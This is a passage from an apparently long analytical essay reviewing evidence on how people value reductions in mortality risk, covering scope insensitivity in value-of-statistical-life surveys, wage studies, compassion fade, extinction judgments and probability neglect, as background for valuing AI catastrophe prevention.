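The result also doesn't depend on people maximising expected wellbeing. Most rival theories of choice under risk give nearly the same answer, as long as people respond smoothly to probabilities. The result fails if people have thresholds. Someone who takes a risk of 28 in 10,000 seriously but treats 27 in 10,000 as no risk would pay the same to cut the risk from 28 to 27 as from 28 to 26. Hammitt regards thresholds as an ad hoc excuse. He also points out that a threshold could instead lead someone to ignore the small cut and pay for the large one, which would be a more than proportional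 response.

The theory applies only to small payments and small risks. The benchmark value of $10,000 for a cut of 0.1 percentage points is a quarter of this person's income, and the formula is even less reliable for risks of 1% or more.

### One population, two values of a statistical life

Suppose a researcher asks one group what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and they offer $500 on average. A similar group offers an average of $600 to avoid a 2 in 10,000 risk. Dividing each payment by the risk avoided gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million for the first group and $3 million for the second. If the second group had offered $1,000, in proportion to the risk, its VSL would also have been $5 million.

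The two groups are alike, so their VSLs differ only because the researcher asked them about cuts of different sizes. The elasticity in this example is 0.26. If it held over a wider range, the VSL would be about $27 million in a survey about a cut of 1 in 100,000 and about $0.9 million in a survey about a cut of 1 in 1,000. An agency could then get almost any VSL it wanted by choosing which survey to use.

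It could also make the same protection look more valuable by splitting it into separate rules. By these offers, two rules that each remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 are worth $1,000 a person, while one rule that removes both risks is worth $600. Hammitt raised this worry at a workshop in October 2000, in reply to Richard Carson, who had defended contingent valuation in the dispute over birds. Carson thought proportionality was desirable but not essential, because other models of risk don't imply it and evidence from real markets was either missing or inconsistent with it. He would be disturbed only if people refused to pay any more for larger cuts.

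Carson's standard is a weak test, which a survey passes if willingness to pay rises by a statistically significant amount when the cut in risk is larger. The strict test requires willingness to pay to rise nearly in proportion to the cut in risk, which an agency assumes whenever it multiplies the value of a statistical life by the number of lives saved.

### How many surveys pass

Hammitt and Graham (1999), in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection*, looked for every contingent valuation study since 1980 that had put a number on the health risk. They found 25. Eleven gave no information about how WTP changed with the size of the cut, which says something about how rarely researchers had checked. The other 14 divide as follows:

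| Type of risk | Studies with usable information | WTP rose significantly with the cut | WTP was close to proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Non-fatal | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Eleven of the 14 passed the weak test, and none passed the strict one. Hammitt and Graham also ran telephone surveys, and again willingness to pay rose less with the size of the risk reduction than theory predicts.

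In a 1985 British survey, Jones-Lee and colleagues found that people offered little more for a larger cut in risk. They told people that they faced an 8 in 100,000 chance of dying on a foreign bus trip, and asked what they would pay to reduce it. The average offer was £137 for a cut of 4 in 100,000 and £155 for a cut of 7 in 100,000, which implies VSLs of £3.4 million and £2.2 million and an elasticity of 0.22. The median offer was £50 for both cuts. Although each person valued both cuts and could compare them, 42% offered the same amount for each, and another 8% offered more for the smaller one.

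Nearly half of the passengers gave the same answer or a worse one, even though they could see the two amounts side by side. This is a problem for the idea that people respond to size whenever they can make that comparison.

Later evidence covers many more surveys but is not much more encouraging. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions from Environmental, Transport, and Health Policies* (2011), Lindhjem, Navrud and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first global meta-analysis of surveys that ask adults to value small cuts in mortality risk. The mean value of a statistical life (VSL) was about $7.4 million in 2005 dollars, and the median was $2.4 million. The two strongest predictors of a survey's VSL were the country's income per person, which should matter, and the size of the risk cut in the question, which in theory should make almost no difference.

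Of the 405 valuations in one version of Lindhjem and colleagues' analysis, fewer than 20% showed even weak sensitivity to the size of the cut, a far lower pass rate than Hammitt and Graham's 11 out of 14. Some of the gap probably comes from surveys that ran no test, which Hammitt and Graham left out of their count. When Lindhjem and colleagues kept only studies that had passed weak tests both within and between groups, the value of a statistical life depended less on the size of the cut. Screening therefore helps, but it discards most of the evidence.

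The OECD's latest review, described in *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* (2025), records whether each survey reported a scope test but keeps the survey either way. The reviewers say that there are no clear, agreed criteria for a good study, and that including a doubtful estimate is safer than excluding a sound one. That choice is defensible, but the resulting average depends partly on which risk reductions researchers happened to ask about.

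### Does it help to draw the risk?

One possible reason for this is that people can't picture such small numbers, so 5 and 10 in 100,000 may both seem tiny. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether pictures would help. They asked each person what they would pay for just one cut in their yearly risk of dying in a car accident, either 5 or 10 in 100,000.

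They also assigned people at random to one of four groups. One group saw no picture. Another saw a linear risk ladder, which marks risks on an evenly spaced scale. Another saw a logarithmic ladder, where each step multiplies the risk, so small risks aren't squashed together at the bottom. The last saw a chart of 25,000 dots, on which a single dot stands for a risk of 4 in 100,000. Hammitt's essay gives early results, with about 275 people in each group:

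| Visual aid | Median WTP, smaller cut | Median WTP, larger cut | Ratio | VSL from smaller cut | VSL from larger cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 | $4.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | $5.6 million | $3.8 million |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | $4.1 million | $3.4 million |
| 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 | $3.2 million | $3.1 million |

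Without a picture, people would pay 10% more for a cut in risk twice as large. With the dots, they would pay 93% more, almost exactly what theory predicts. In the published version, Corso and colleagues report that willingness to pay rose with the size of the cut in all three groups that saw a picture, but not in the group that saw none. The increase was consistent with proportionality in the groups that saw the logarithmic ladder or the dots, but not in the group that saw the linear ladder.

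This experiment is the best evidence that scope insensitivity about risk is partly a failure of communication. People who saw a picture of dots offered about 31% less for the smaller cut in risk, and 20% more for the larger one, than people who saw no picture. Nobody in the experiment could compare two cuts, so people don't always need a comparison to respond to size.

But the experiment was small. In the early results, the 95% confidence interval for the dots group runs from about 1.3 to 2.9 times as much for the larger cut as for the smaller one, which is consistent with either a fairly weak response or a proportional one. The difference between the dots group and the group with no picture falls just short of statistical significance. The larger cut was also only twice the smaller one, so we can't tell whether the dots would still work for a cut ten or a hundred times as large.

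A Canadian survey from the same period is less reassuring. Alan Krupnick, Maureen Cropper and colleagues showed people aged 40 to 75 at a test centre in Hamilton, Ontario, a grid of 1,000 squares, some filled in to represent their chance of dying over the next ten years. People practised adding and erasing squares and took a short comprehension test before saying whether they would buy a product that cut their annual risk by 1 in 10,000 or by 5 in 10,000. Cropper reported at the workshop in the Environmental Law Institute volume that more people would pay the stated price for the larger cut, but that willingness to pay was not proportional to the size of the cut under any of the statistical models the team tried.

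Their VSL was about C$3.8 million for the smaller cut and C$1.2 million for one five times as large. That implies offers of roughly C$380 and C$600 a year, an elasticity of about 0.28. These people had a good picture, some training and a long time horizon, and they still responded weakly to the size of the cut. Many said they would pay nothing, and those asked why typically answered that the change in risk was too small or that they couldn't afford it. The researchers had not found that people who would pay nothing understood probabilities any worse than the others.

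Disbelief may also explain some of this insensitivity. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has written much of the literature on the VSL, suggested that people blend the number in the question with their own view of how well the programme will work. Their offers could then be proportional to the risk cut they expect, even if they aren't proportional to the one stated. To check this, a researcher would have to ask people how large a cut they expected.

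### What dangerous jobs pay

Many US officials avoid these problems by estimating the VSL from wages. If workers in one job face a 3 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying, and workers in an otherwise similar job face 2 in 10,000 and earn $500 less a year, the extra pay implies a VSL of $5 million. Economists can't find pairs of jobs that differ only in risk, so they fit a statistical model that predicts each worker's wage from the fatal accident rate in their industry or occupation and from traits such as education, experience and age. The VSL comes from how much the predicted wage rises with the accident rate.

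Wage studies have the advantage of using real choices. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* (2025) also lists their drawbacks. The studies cover only people of working age, and mostly sudden accidents. Economists can't easily tell whether workers know the real risk. The results also depend on the model. Reynolds, Nahm and MacMillan (2022) found a VSL for Australian workers of between A$9.7 million and A$34.9 million, depending on the specification.

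Wage studies don't settle the question of scope either. A model with a single term for risk assumes that each extra unit of risk raises wages by about the same percentage, so its estimates are nearly proportional to risk however workers actually value it. The model estimates the price of risk near the levels that workers face, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a hundred times the risk.

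Estimates that don't rely on wages can be lower. Kelly Bishop and others (2024) studied how much more Americans pay for houses in places where people live longer, and estimated that a 67-year-old could buy a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk of death for less than $3,453. That is about a third of the benchmark's $10,000 for the same cut, although the buyers were older than most workers. Contingent valuation surveys in the OECD's data also yield lower VSLs than wage studies, by roughly $2 million to $2.5 million in most versions of the comparison.

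### Do workers get extra pay for danger at all?

In *Risk without reward*, Dorman and Boden (2021) argue that economists have never properly established that workers get higher pay for more dangerous jobs. They also criticize the political argument that the government has less reason to regulate workplace safety if workers are already paid fairly for danger. They think this argument ignores how much more power employers have than workers.

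Their statistical objection is that industries differ in many ways besides danger. Some have more machinery per worker, or fewer competitors, and can pay more for those reasons. If the model leaves out these differences, its estimate of the extra pay for risk will include their effect on wages. They also find it odd that economists have a whole literature claiming to find extra pay for danger, but not for any other unpleasant feature of a job.

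The statistician Andrew Gelman also doubts that workers are paid more for taking dangerous jobs. He points out that the most dangerous jobs pay badly and that highly paid jobs are mostly safe, so a simple comparison finds a negative wage premium for danger. Analysts then add variables until the premium turns positive, and after that there is no obvious point at which to stop adding them. In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), he criticizes the *New York Times* for presenting wage premiums as an established fact.

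The economists who reviewed Dorman and Boden's paper thought the bias ran the other way. More productive workers can choose jobs that are both safer and better paid, so a model that doesn't account for productivity will understate the extra pay workers demand for danger. Dorman replies that leaving out facts about employers pushes the estimate up, and that the evidence for this has grown stronger.

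The defenders also say that a miner's pay should be compared with that of someone with similar skills in a safer job, not with a banker's. Readers of Gelman's post pointed him to newer studies with better designs, including one on fishing crews and one on how pay changes after safety inspections. Dorman accepts that crews in Alaska may well get extra pay for danger, because everyone knows the risks and capable workers are scarce. But he doubts that the fishing study separated pay for danger from pay for the misery of working in bad weather, and he wanted the inspection study to show how the effect varied between workplaces.

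Some people are surely paid extra for danger. One reader mentioned that Russia offers contract soldiers in Ukraine more than double the average wage, plus signing bonuses. But a VSL needs to be a single price of risk that applies to a whole country, and it is much less clear that one exists. Gelman made a similar point, that we can learn little from the soldiers' pay about what a civilian would pay to avoid a pollutant.

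Publication bias may also inflate VSL estimates, because researchers and journals may prefer large, positive results to small or negative ones. The OECD reports that Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) corrected the wage studies for this bias and found a mean VSL 70% to 80% lower. If that were right, a VSL of $10 million would fall to $2–3 million, and the $3.4 trillion benchmark would fall to $0.7–1 trillion.

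Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, attribute an even larger share of the average survey-based VSL, about 90%, to publication bias. They recommend using wage estimates instead, adjusted for a country's income. The OECD reviewers did not correct for publication bias because the methods for detecting it rest on debatable assumptions and no official guidance recommends a correction. Their average for the United States, from 38 recent wage and survey studies, is $7.2 million, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.4 million to $8.9 million. The interval doesn't account for publication bias, so the real uncertainty is much wider.

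In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives saved when it sets limits on fine particles and ozone, according to the *New York Times* article that Gelman criticised. It still counts what the limits cost companies.

### What would Americans pay for less gun violence?

Most of the surveys so far asked about private safety, such as a product that protects only the buyer. A policy on AI would protect everybody, and the closest recent example is a survey about guns. For *Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States*, Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig (2025) surveyed 660 people from a nationally representative panel in the summer of 2022. They asked whether people would vote for a package of state policies against murders, mass shootings, other shootings and robberies with guns if their taxes rose by $75, $200, $500 or $1,200 a year. Anyone who said yes was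 then asked about double the amount, and anyone who said no or was unsure was asked about half.

The main result is that the average household would pay $744 a year for a 20% reduction in gun violence, or $97.6 billion a year across 131 million households.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the sample that the policies would cut gun violence by 40% instead of 20%. Mean WTP for the larger cut was $891 in their preferred analysis and $957 in a simpler one that left out personal characteristics. People were significantly more likely to vote for the more effective package, so the survey passes the weak test. But they would pay only 20% to 29% more for a programme that prevents twice as much violence. The elasticity is between 0.26 and 0.36, about the same as in the Canadian survey of private risk and not far above that in the British bus survey.

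The weak response to larger cuts affects the study's main comparison. A separate estimate, based on the costs of injuries and deaths, puts the annual cost of gun assaults at $235.9 billion. Over 90% of that comes from multiplying homicides by a VSL of around $10.7 million. By this method, a 20% reduction would save $47.2 billion, and Cook and colleagues conclude that people value safety from guns at about twice that amount. For a 40% reduction, the injury method gives $94.4 billion and the survey gives about $117 billion, only 24% more. So the claim that WTP is twice as high depends on using the 20% reduction.

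There are reasons not to expect willingness to pay to rise in full proportion to the reduction in gun violence. Cook and colleagues mention limited budgets and say that people may not value risk reductions in proportion to their size. Besides lowering the chance of being killed, the policy should reduce fear and spare people from moving house or avoiding certain streets. Some people might get most of that relief from the first 20% reduction. Others may have doubted that any set of state policies could reduce gun violence by 40%, although the researchers chose that figure because recent studies of policing and behavioural programmes made it seem plausible.

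People's beliefs about their own risk may matter more than the percentages. About 43% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that they would be a victim of gun violence within five years. The gun homicide rate was about 6 per 100,000 people a year, so this looks like a large overestimate, even after adding robberies and injuries. A respondent who believes this is valuing a far bigger cut in risk than the one an agency would count.

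In a 1998 survey by two of the same researchers, Americans said they would pay a total of $24.5 billion for a 30% reduction in gun violence, or $44.6 billion in 2022 prices. By 2022 the total had more than doubled, even though the reduction was only 20%. Incomes, population and shootings all rose in between, and the researchers attribute the increase to them. Still, the total depended more on the year of the survey than on whether the policy prevented 20% or 40% of the violence.

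### Do deaths that come all at once cost more?

Road accidents kill a few people at a time, while a plane crash or an AI catastrophe would kill many at once. If people would pay extra to avoid deaths that happen in a single event, an ordinary VSL would undervalue protection against AI catastrophe.

The theory behind the VSL gives no reason to expect a premium, because it concerns a person's own chance of dying, and a 1 in 10,000 chance is just as bad for them whether they would die alone or with a million others. Any premium would have to come from something else, such as concern for other people, dread, or the damage to a society that loses many members at once.

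The evidence from the OECD review is indirect. The reviewers sorted VSL estimates by type of hazard and compared each type with accidents at work. Their "disaster" group covers nuclear accidents and house fires, and their "natural disaster" group covers avalanches, floods and earthquakes. Neither group's VSL differed significantly from the VSL for accidents at work. In the simplest model, the VSL for disasters was $2 million higher than for accidents at work, but in two of the other three models it was $1.3 million to $1.9 million lower. The reviewers found a clear premium only for cancer, and the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) advises governments not to adjust the VSL for the type of risk.

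That advice makes sense for keeping policies consistent, but the data don't rule out a large premium. The 95% confidence interval around the $2 million figure runs from $4.5 million below the value for accidents at work to $8.6 million above it. The categories also group deaths by hazard rather than by the number of people killed, so house fires, which kill a family at most, are in the same group as nuclear accidents. Even the nuclear surveys asked people what they would pay to lower their own risk, so their answers might leave out most of what they feel about losing a whole town.

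## How do people weigh large death tolls, extinction and small probabilities?

The surveys on road deaths and private safety asked people about their own risk. An AI catastrophe would also kill strangers, possibly billions, and psychologists have separately studied how people value strangers' lives. Their experiments use refugee camps, famine appeals and invented diseases, and the participants are often students who rate a programme or give away a few dollars, so the results are a poor guide to how much anyone would pay to prevent a disaster. But the experiments vary the number of people in danger, sometimes up to hundreds of thousands, which surveys about private safety can't do.

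### The same lives in a larger disaster

In 1994 more than a million Rwandans fled to Zaire, and many caught cholera from dirty water. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) used the crisis to test whether saving a fixed number of lives seems less worthwhile when more people are in danger.

In one study, 54 economics students imagined themselves as officials choosing between programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a jobs programme and a roads programme, on a scale from −6 to 6, but did not compare the two camps with each other. The small camp scored 0.45 on average and the large one −0.20. When the students were asked at the end which camp was the better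 place to save lives, 44% chose the smaller one and 42% had no preference.

In the next experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane to small or large camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time.

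In the last experiment, which came closest to a valuation, the researchers asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million from a charity. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives (about $1,100 a life) for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives ($100 a life) for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100 lives, or $100,000 a life.

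People could have good reasons to prefer the smaller camp. A plane with too little water might start a riot in a large camp, or the people it saved there might catch cholera again. When the researchers checked the first experiment's written answers for this reasoning, only one student had mentioned riots. Seven had mentioned infection, and several of those seven thought it was a reason to help the larger camp.

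Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues thought the results might arise because people perceive lives saved much as they perceive light. A candle makes a big difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. They cite an earlier study in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. Perceived size rose with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war that killed ten times as many people seemed only about twice as big. This power is like a scope elasticity, but it describes how large a war seemed, not what anyone would pay to prevent it. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the power rose to 0.99, so perceived size was almost exactly proportional to the toll.

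Paul Slovic, a psychologist on the team, has built a broader account on this work. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, argues that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is one of many. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term "psychic numbing" to describe how Hiroshima survivors stopped feeling. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, connects psychic numbing to prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model, in which each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

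The refugee camp findings have only partly replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment gave the original result both times. The experiment with paired programmes gave the opposite result all three times, with people preferring to save the 4,500 refugees in the larger camp.

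A difference between the two original questionnaires might explain this. The plane questionnaire gave percentages: the plane would raise a small camp's supply of clean water from 5% to 50% of what it needed, and a large camp's from 5% to 7%. The questionnaire about paired programmes gave only the number of refugees. People may follow a percentage when they can see it and otherwise feel that the larger camp needs more help. This remains a guess, because Ziano and colleagues also consider other causes, including ideology and how much people knew. Either way, whether a larger disaster numbs people depends heavily on how a researcher describes it.

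### One child or many

Slovic's claim that people care most about a single victim comes mainly from experiments on charity. For *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and a short description of a little girl, and others gave statistics about hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

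Half the participants had first read a short note explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The note cut the average gift to the girl to $1.36, while the gift to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. Participants who read the note treated the two cases more consistently, but only because they gave less to the girl.

*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) tested whether generosity falls as soon as there is a second victim. Swedish students saw the photographs, names and ages of one, two or eight children.

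| Experiment | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 students, hypothetical gift | 37.7 | 26.3 | |
| 168 students, real gift | 24.5 | 21.5 | |
| 107 students, each giving to all group sizes | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 131 students, hypothetical gift | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

The amounts are average donations in Swedish crowns. They fall in every row as the number of children rises, so the scope elasticity is negative. The drops are smaller where the money was real, and the drop from 24.5 to 21.5 crowns is significant only in a one-sided test.

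Larger experiments have mostly failed to find the same effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment with the little girl, by Maier and colleagues (2024), which found no effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the original letters differed in much more than the number of victims. The letter about the girl included a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help, while the letter with statistics did none of these things. Hart and colleagues removed these differences in two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 people, and found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many.

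By contrast, *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) found, in a study of 1,177 Americans, that people who read about eight children from Darfur felt more compassion than those who read about one, but donated about the same amount. A repeat of a famous Israeli experiment on sick children, with 1,835 Americans, found that people would give no more to one child than to a group of eight.

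Meta-analyses also disagree. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) pools 41 studies with 13,259 people and concludes that larger groups of victims get less help. But the 95 samples in those studies average only about 140 people each, and small studies are easier to publish when their results are striking. In an earlier meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley (2016) found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people helped, and almost none in the three largest studies. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the correlation fell to 0.002.

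The stronger claim, that people care less as more people suffer, rests mostly on small studies. Better evidence supports the weaker claim that the number of victims has little effect on how much people give. In the Darfur study, eight children needed eight times as much help as one, but people gave roughly the same amount in both cases.

Support for government policy may also work differently from charitable giving. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, cited by Hart and colleagues, found that Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing information about poverty in general than after a story about one poor person. Hart had earlier found more support for climate policy when a news story described many polar bears in danger instead of one. A story about one person can lead people to blame that person, while a story about many people makes the problem look like one for governments.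 In the two later experiments, though, the number of victims made no significant difference to support for policies either.

### Why larger numbers add so little

Researchers have at least four explanations for the weak response to numbers, and each suggests a different remedy.

The comparison with candles illustrates diminishing sensitivity, the idea that people register the size of a disaster roughly as they register brightness, so each further death adds less. The psychologist Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, traces this to the death tolls people have come across. Most fatal events kill a few people and hardly any kill thousands. If people judge a toll by how it ranks among the ones they know, 20 deaths will seem much worse than 5, because many familiar accidents fall in between. Tolls of 200,000 and 300,000 will seem nearly equal, because both outrank almost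 everything. The model predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will react differently from people in Britain, where a medium-sized disaster is shocking.

Another explanation is that people lose feeling as the number of victims grows. Västfjäll and colleagues measured activity in the cheek muscles that people use to smile, which was highest when students looked at one child and lower for two or eight. This decline in activity statistically accounted for the fall in donations, but the negative feelings they measured did not. Describing the children as one family removed most of the fall in donations. Students would give 32.1 crowns to eight siblings and 20.0 to eight unrelated children.

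Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed a rival explanation in 2011, that people do feel more for a group but suppress the feeling because they expect it to be costly. In their experiment, people felt more compassion for one child than for eight only when they expected to be asked for money. The 2022 Darfur study repeated the experiment with ten times as many people and found more compassion for eight children whether or not people expected the request. This result counts against both Cameron and Payne's theory and the idea that feeling normally peaks at a single victim.

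People may also think their help is too small to matter. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded in a 1997 study that identified victims get more help mainly because they make up a larger share of the people at risk. Rescuing a girl from a well saves everyone in danger, while spending the same money on road safety saves a tiny share of the people at risk. The John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion* describes experiments by Daniel Lim and David DeSteno in which compassion stopped fading once people believed their actions would make a difference. The 2019 meta-analysis also found that when there were more victims, people expected to have less impact and to feel less good about giving. That good feeling is close to what economists call warm glow.

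The Swedish evidence is weaker on this point. Students thought their gift was slightly less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one (4.1 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), but this did not explain why they gave less.

The fourth explanation is that people can't tell whether a number is large when they see it alone. The psychologist Christopher Hsee called this the evaluability hypothesis. In his best-known example, people considered two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary (separate evaluation) offered more for the one in perfect condition, because a torn cover is easy to judge but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both (joint evaluation) offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

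Much the same happens with lives. At the end of their last experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues showed students all three treatments together, with the number of deaths each would prevent. The treatment for the smallest disease would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, and the treatment for the largest would save 20,000 of 290,000. Only about 16% ranked the treatments by the share of patients saved, although 65% of the same students had just required treatments for larger diseases to save more lives.

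Meier's *Compassion for all* found the same reversal in charity appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where people see many appeals at once. Appeals that seemed to be for more victims raised more money, although each extra victim added less as the group grew.

Evaluability has the best support of the four explanations, since putting the options side by side changes people's answers in both surveys and the field. The others may still contribute, and seeing the options together didn't fully remove scope insensitivity in the British bus survey.

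### Is extinction worse than almost everyone dying?

These experiments all vary the number of deaths, but none of them tests how people judge human extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank these in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which gap is bigger. He expected most people to say the gap between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because civilisation could recover from the first and might last for a very long time, whereas extinction would make that impossible.

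Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the question to members of the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and "peace" with "no catastrophe", and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. People ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected ranking then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

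They recruited 1,251 British adults and assigned them at random to five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
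| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Every version produced a higher share than the plain question did, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked the plain question focus on the victims, and see the two catastrophes as similar because both kill most people alive. The zebra and sterilisation versions weaken that focus. The reminder prompts people to consider the future, which many had evidently left out.

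Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions, 37% found extinction uniquely bad when they answered the plain question, and 77% did when they read about the wonderful future. Among 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, the shares were 86% and 95%, respectively.

Most of the public gave the answer that a strictly proportional count of deaths implies, so the result doesn't show scope insensitivity. Killing 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%, so someone who cares equally about every death and nothing else should say that the first gap is bigger. About four in five people did. Parfit's answer requires the further belief that the lives and achievements extinction would prevent also matter. The result therefore shows that most people don't spontaneously take those future losses into account.

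The versions that moved people most are the hardest to interpret. The reminder told people that extinction would leave no future for humanity, which is close to stating Parfit's argument, and some may have agreed out of politeness. Even so, half the British and most Americans didn't change sides. The version with the wonderful future also promised that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its people. Someone who doubts that recovery, or expects a grim future, has much less reason to agree with Parfit. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people thought the future would be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one thought extinction was worse.

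About 78% of those 183 people called human extinction bad. On average they felt strongly that it must be prevented (6.0 on a seven-point scale), and they leaned towards funding prevention ahead of areas such as education and health care.

Matthew Coleman, Caviola and others later asked people how high a priority preventing extinction should be. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants wanted societies to spend much more on it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should become the highest priority. Arguments barely changed their minds. People with such a threshold would see preventing extinction as one good cause among several whether the chance was 5% or 10%, even though the expected number of deaths is twice as high at 10%.

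### When strong feelings drown out the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He thinks this happens mainly when the outcome provokes strong feelings.

He relies most on an experiment in Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee's 2001 paper *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked students what they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. To avoid losing $20, the median offers were $1 and $18, roughly in line with the odds. To avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock, they were $7 and $10, so a probability 99 times as high raised the median offer only 1.4 times. The elasticity is about 0.08 for the shock and 0.63 for the money.

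In a similar test, Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. When the risk was ten times as high, the average offer was less than three times as high with the plain description and less than twice as high with the gruesome one.

Both experiments used small groups of students. Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, which reran 28 psychology experiments with thousands of people, did not find this reversal. The project didn't test the result for the shocks, which may still be sound, but the evidence that emotion makes people ignore probability is weaker than the claim's fame suggests.

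Probability neglect may occur even without strong emotion. In experiments by Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), people read about a chemical plant with a yearly chance of a fatal accident of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They judged the plant about equally risky at all three probabilities, and told the risks apart only when the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with more familiar risks. This resembles Hsee's dictionary result, because people unfamiliar with chemical plants have no idea whether 1 in a million is high.

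People also give a lot of weight to the chance that nobody dies. Västfjäll and colleagues asked American students to plan for a train leaking toxic gas. One plan had equal chances of 60 and 40 deaths, and the other had equal chances of 150 deaths and none. The second plan's expected death toll was 75, compared with 50 for the first, yet about half the students chose it, and many explained that it might save everybody. When the better outcome of the second plan was instead the death of one named chemical engineer, only 34% chose it, although the expected death toll had risen by just half a person.

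### When people ignore unlikely losses

People make the opposite mistake with insurance. Suppose a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying a $200,000 house, so the expected loss is $200 a year. Someone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay more than that for full cover, and an insurer has to charge more to meet its costs.

A meta-analysis of insurance surveys found that people say they would pay, on average, only 64% of the expected loss. At that rate, the average owner would offer about $128 for the flood policy, which is too little for any unsubsidised insurer to sell it to them.

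Averages don't show how differently people respond to small risks. In laboratory auctions that Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey ran in 1993, some people bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, others bid several times the expected loss, and few bid close to it. People seem either to dismiss a small chance as too low to worry about or to accept that it is real and then give little weight to how small it is.

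Carelessness doesn't explain all of this, since owners may expect the government to help after a flood or doubt that the insurer will pay. Neither reason applies in a laboratory auction, though, where losses and payouts are certain to follow the rules.

Personal experience leads people to dismiss small probabilities. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it out. Those who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who learned from experience gave them too little. Part of the reason is that someone who tries a gamble 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 1% probability. Similarly, flood insurance sales rise after a flood and fall back over the following years.

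People are therefore likely to neglect the odds when something, such as a frightening description or a recent disaster, has made them imagine the outcome clearly. They are likely to dismiss the risk when the outcome is presented only as a number and nobody has seen it happen. The same person can do both at different times, and in both cases the size of the probability hardly affects the answer.

### What follows for AI catastrophe

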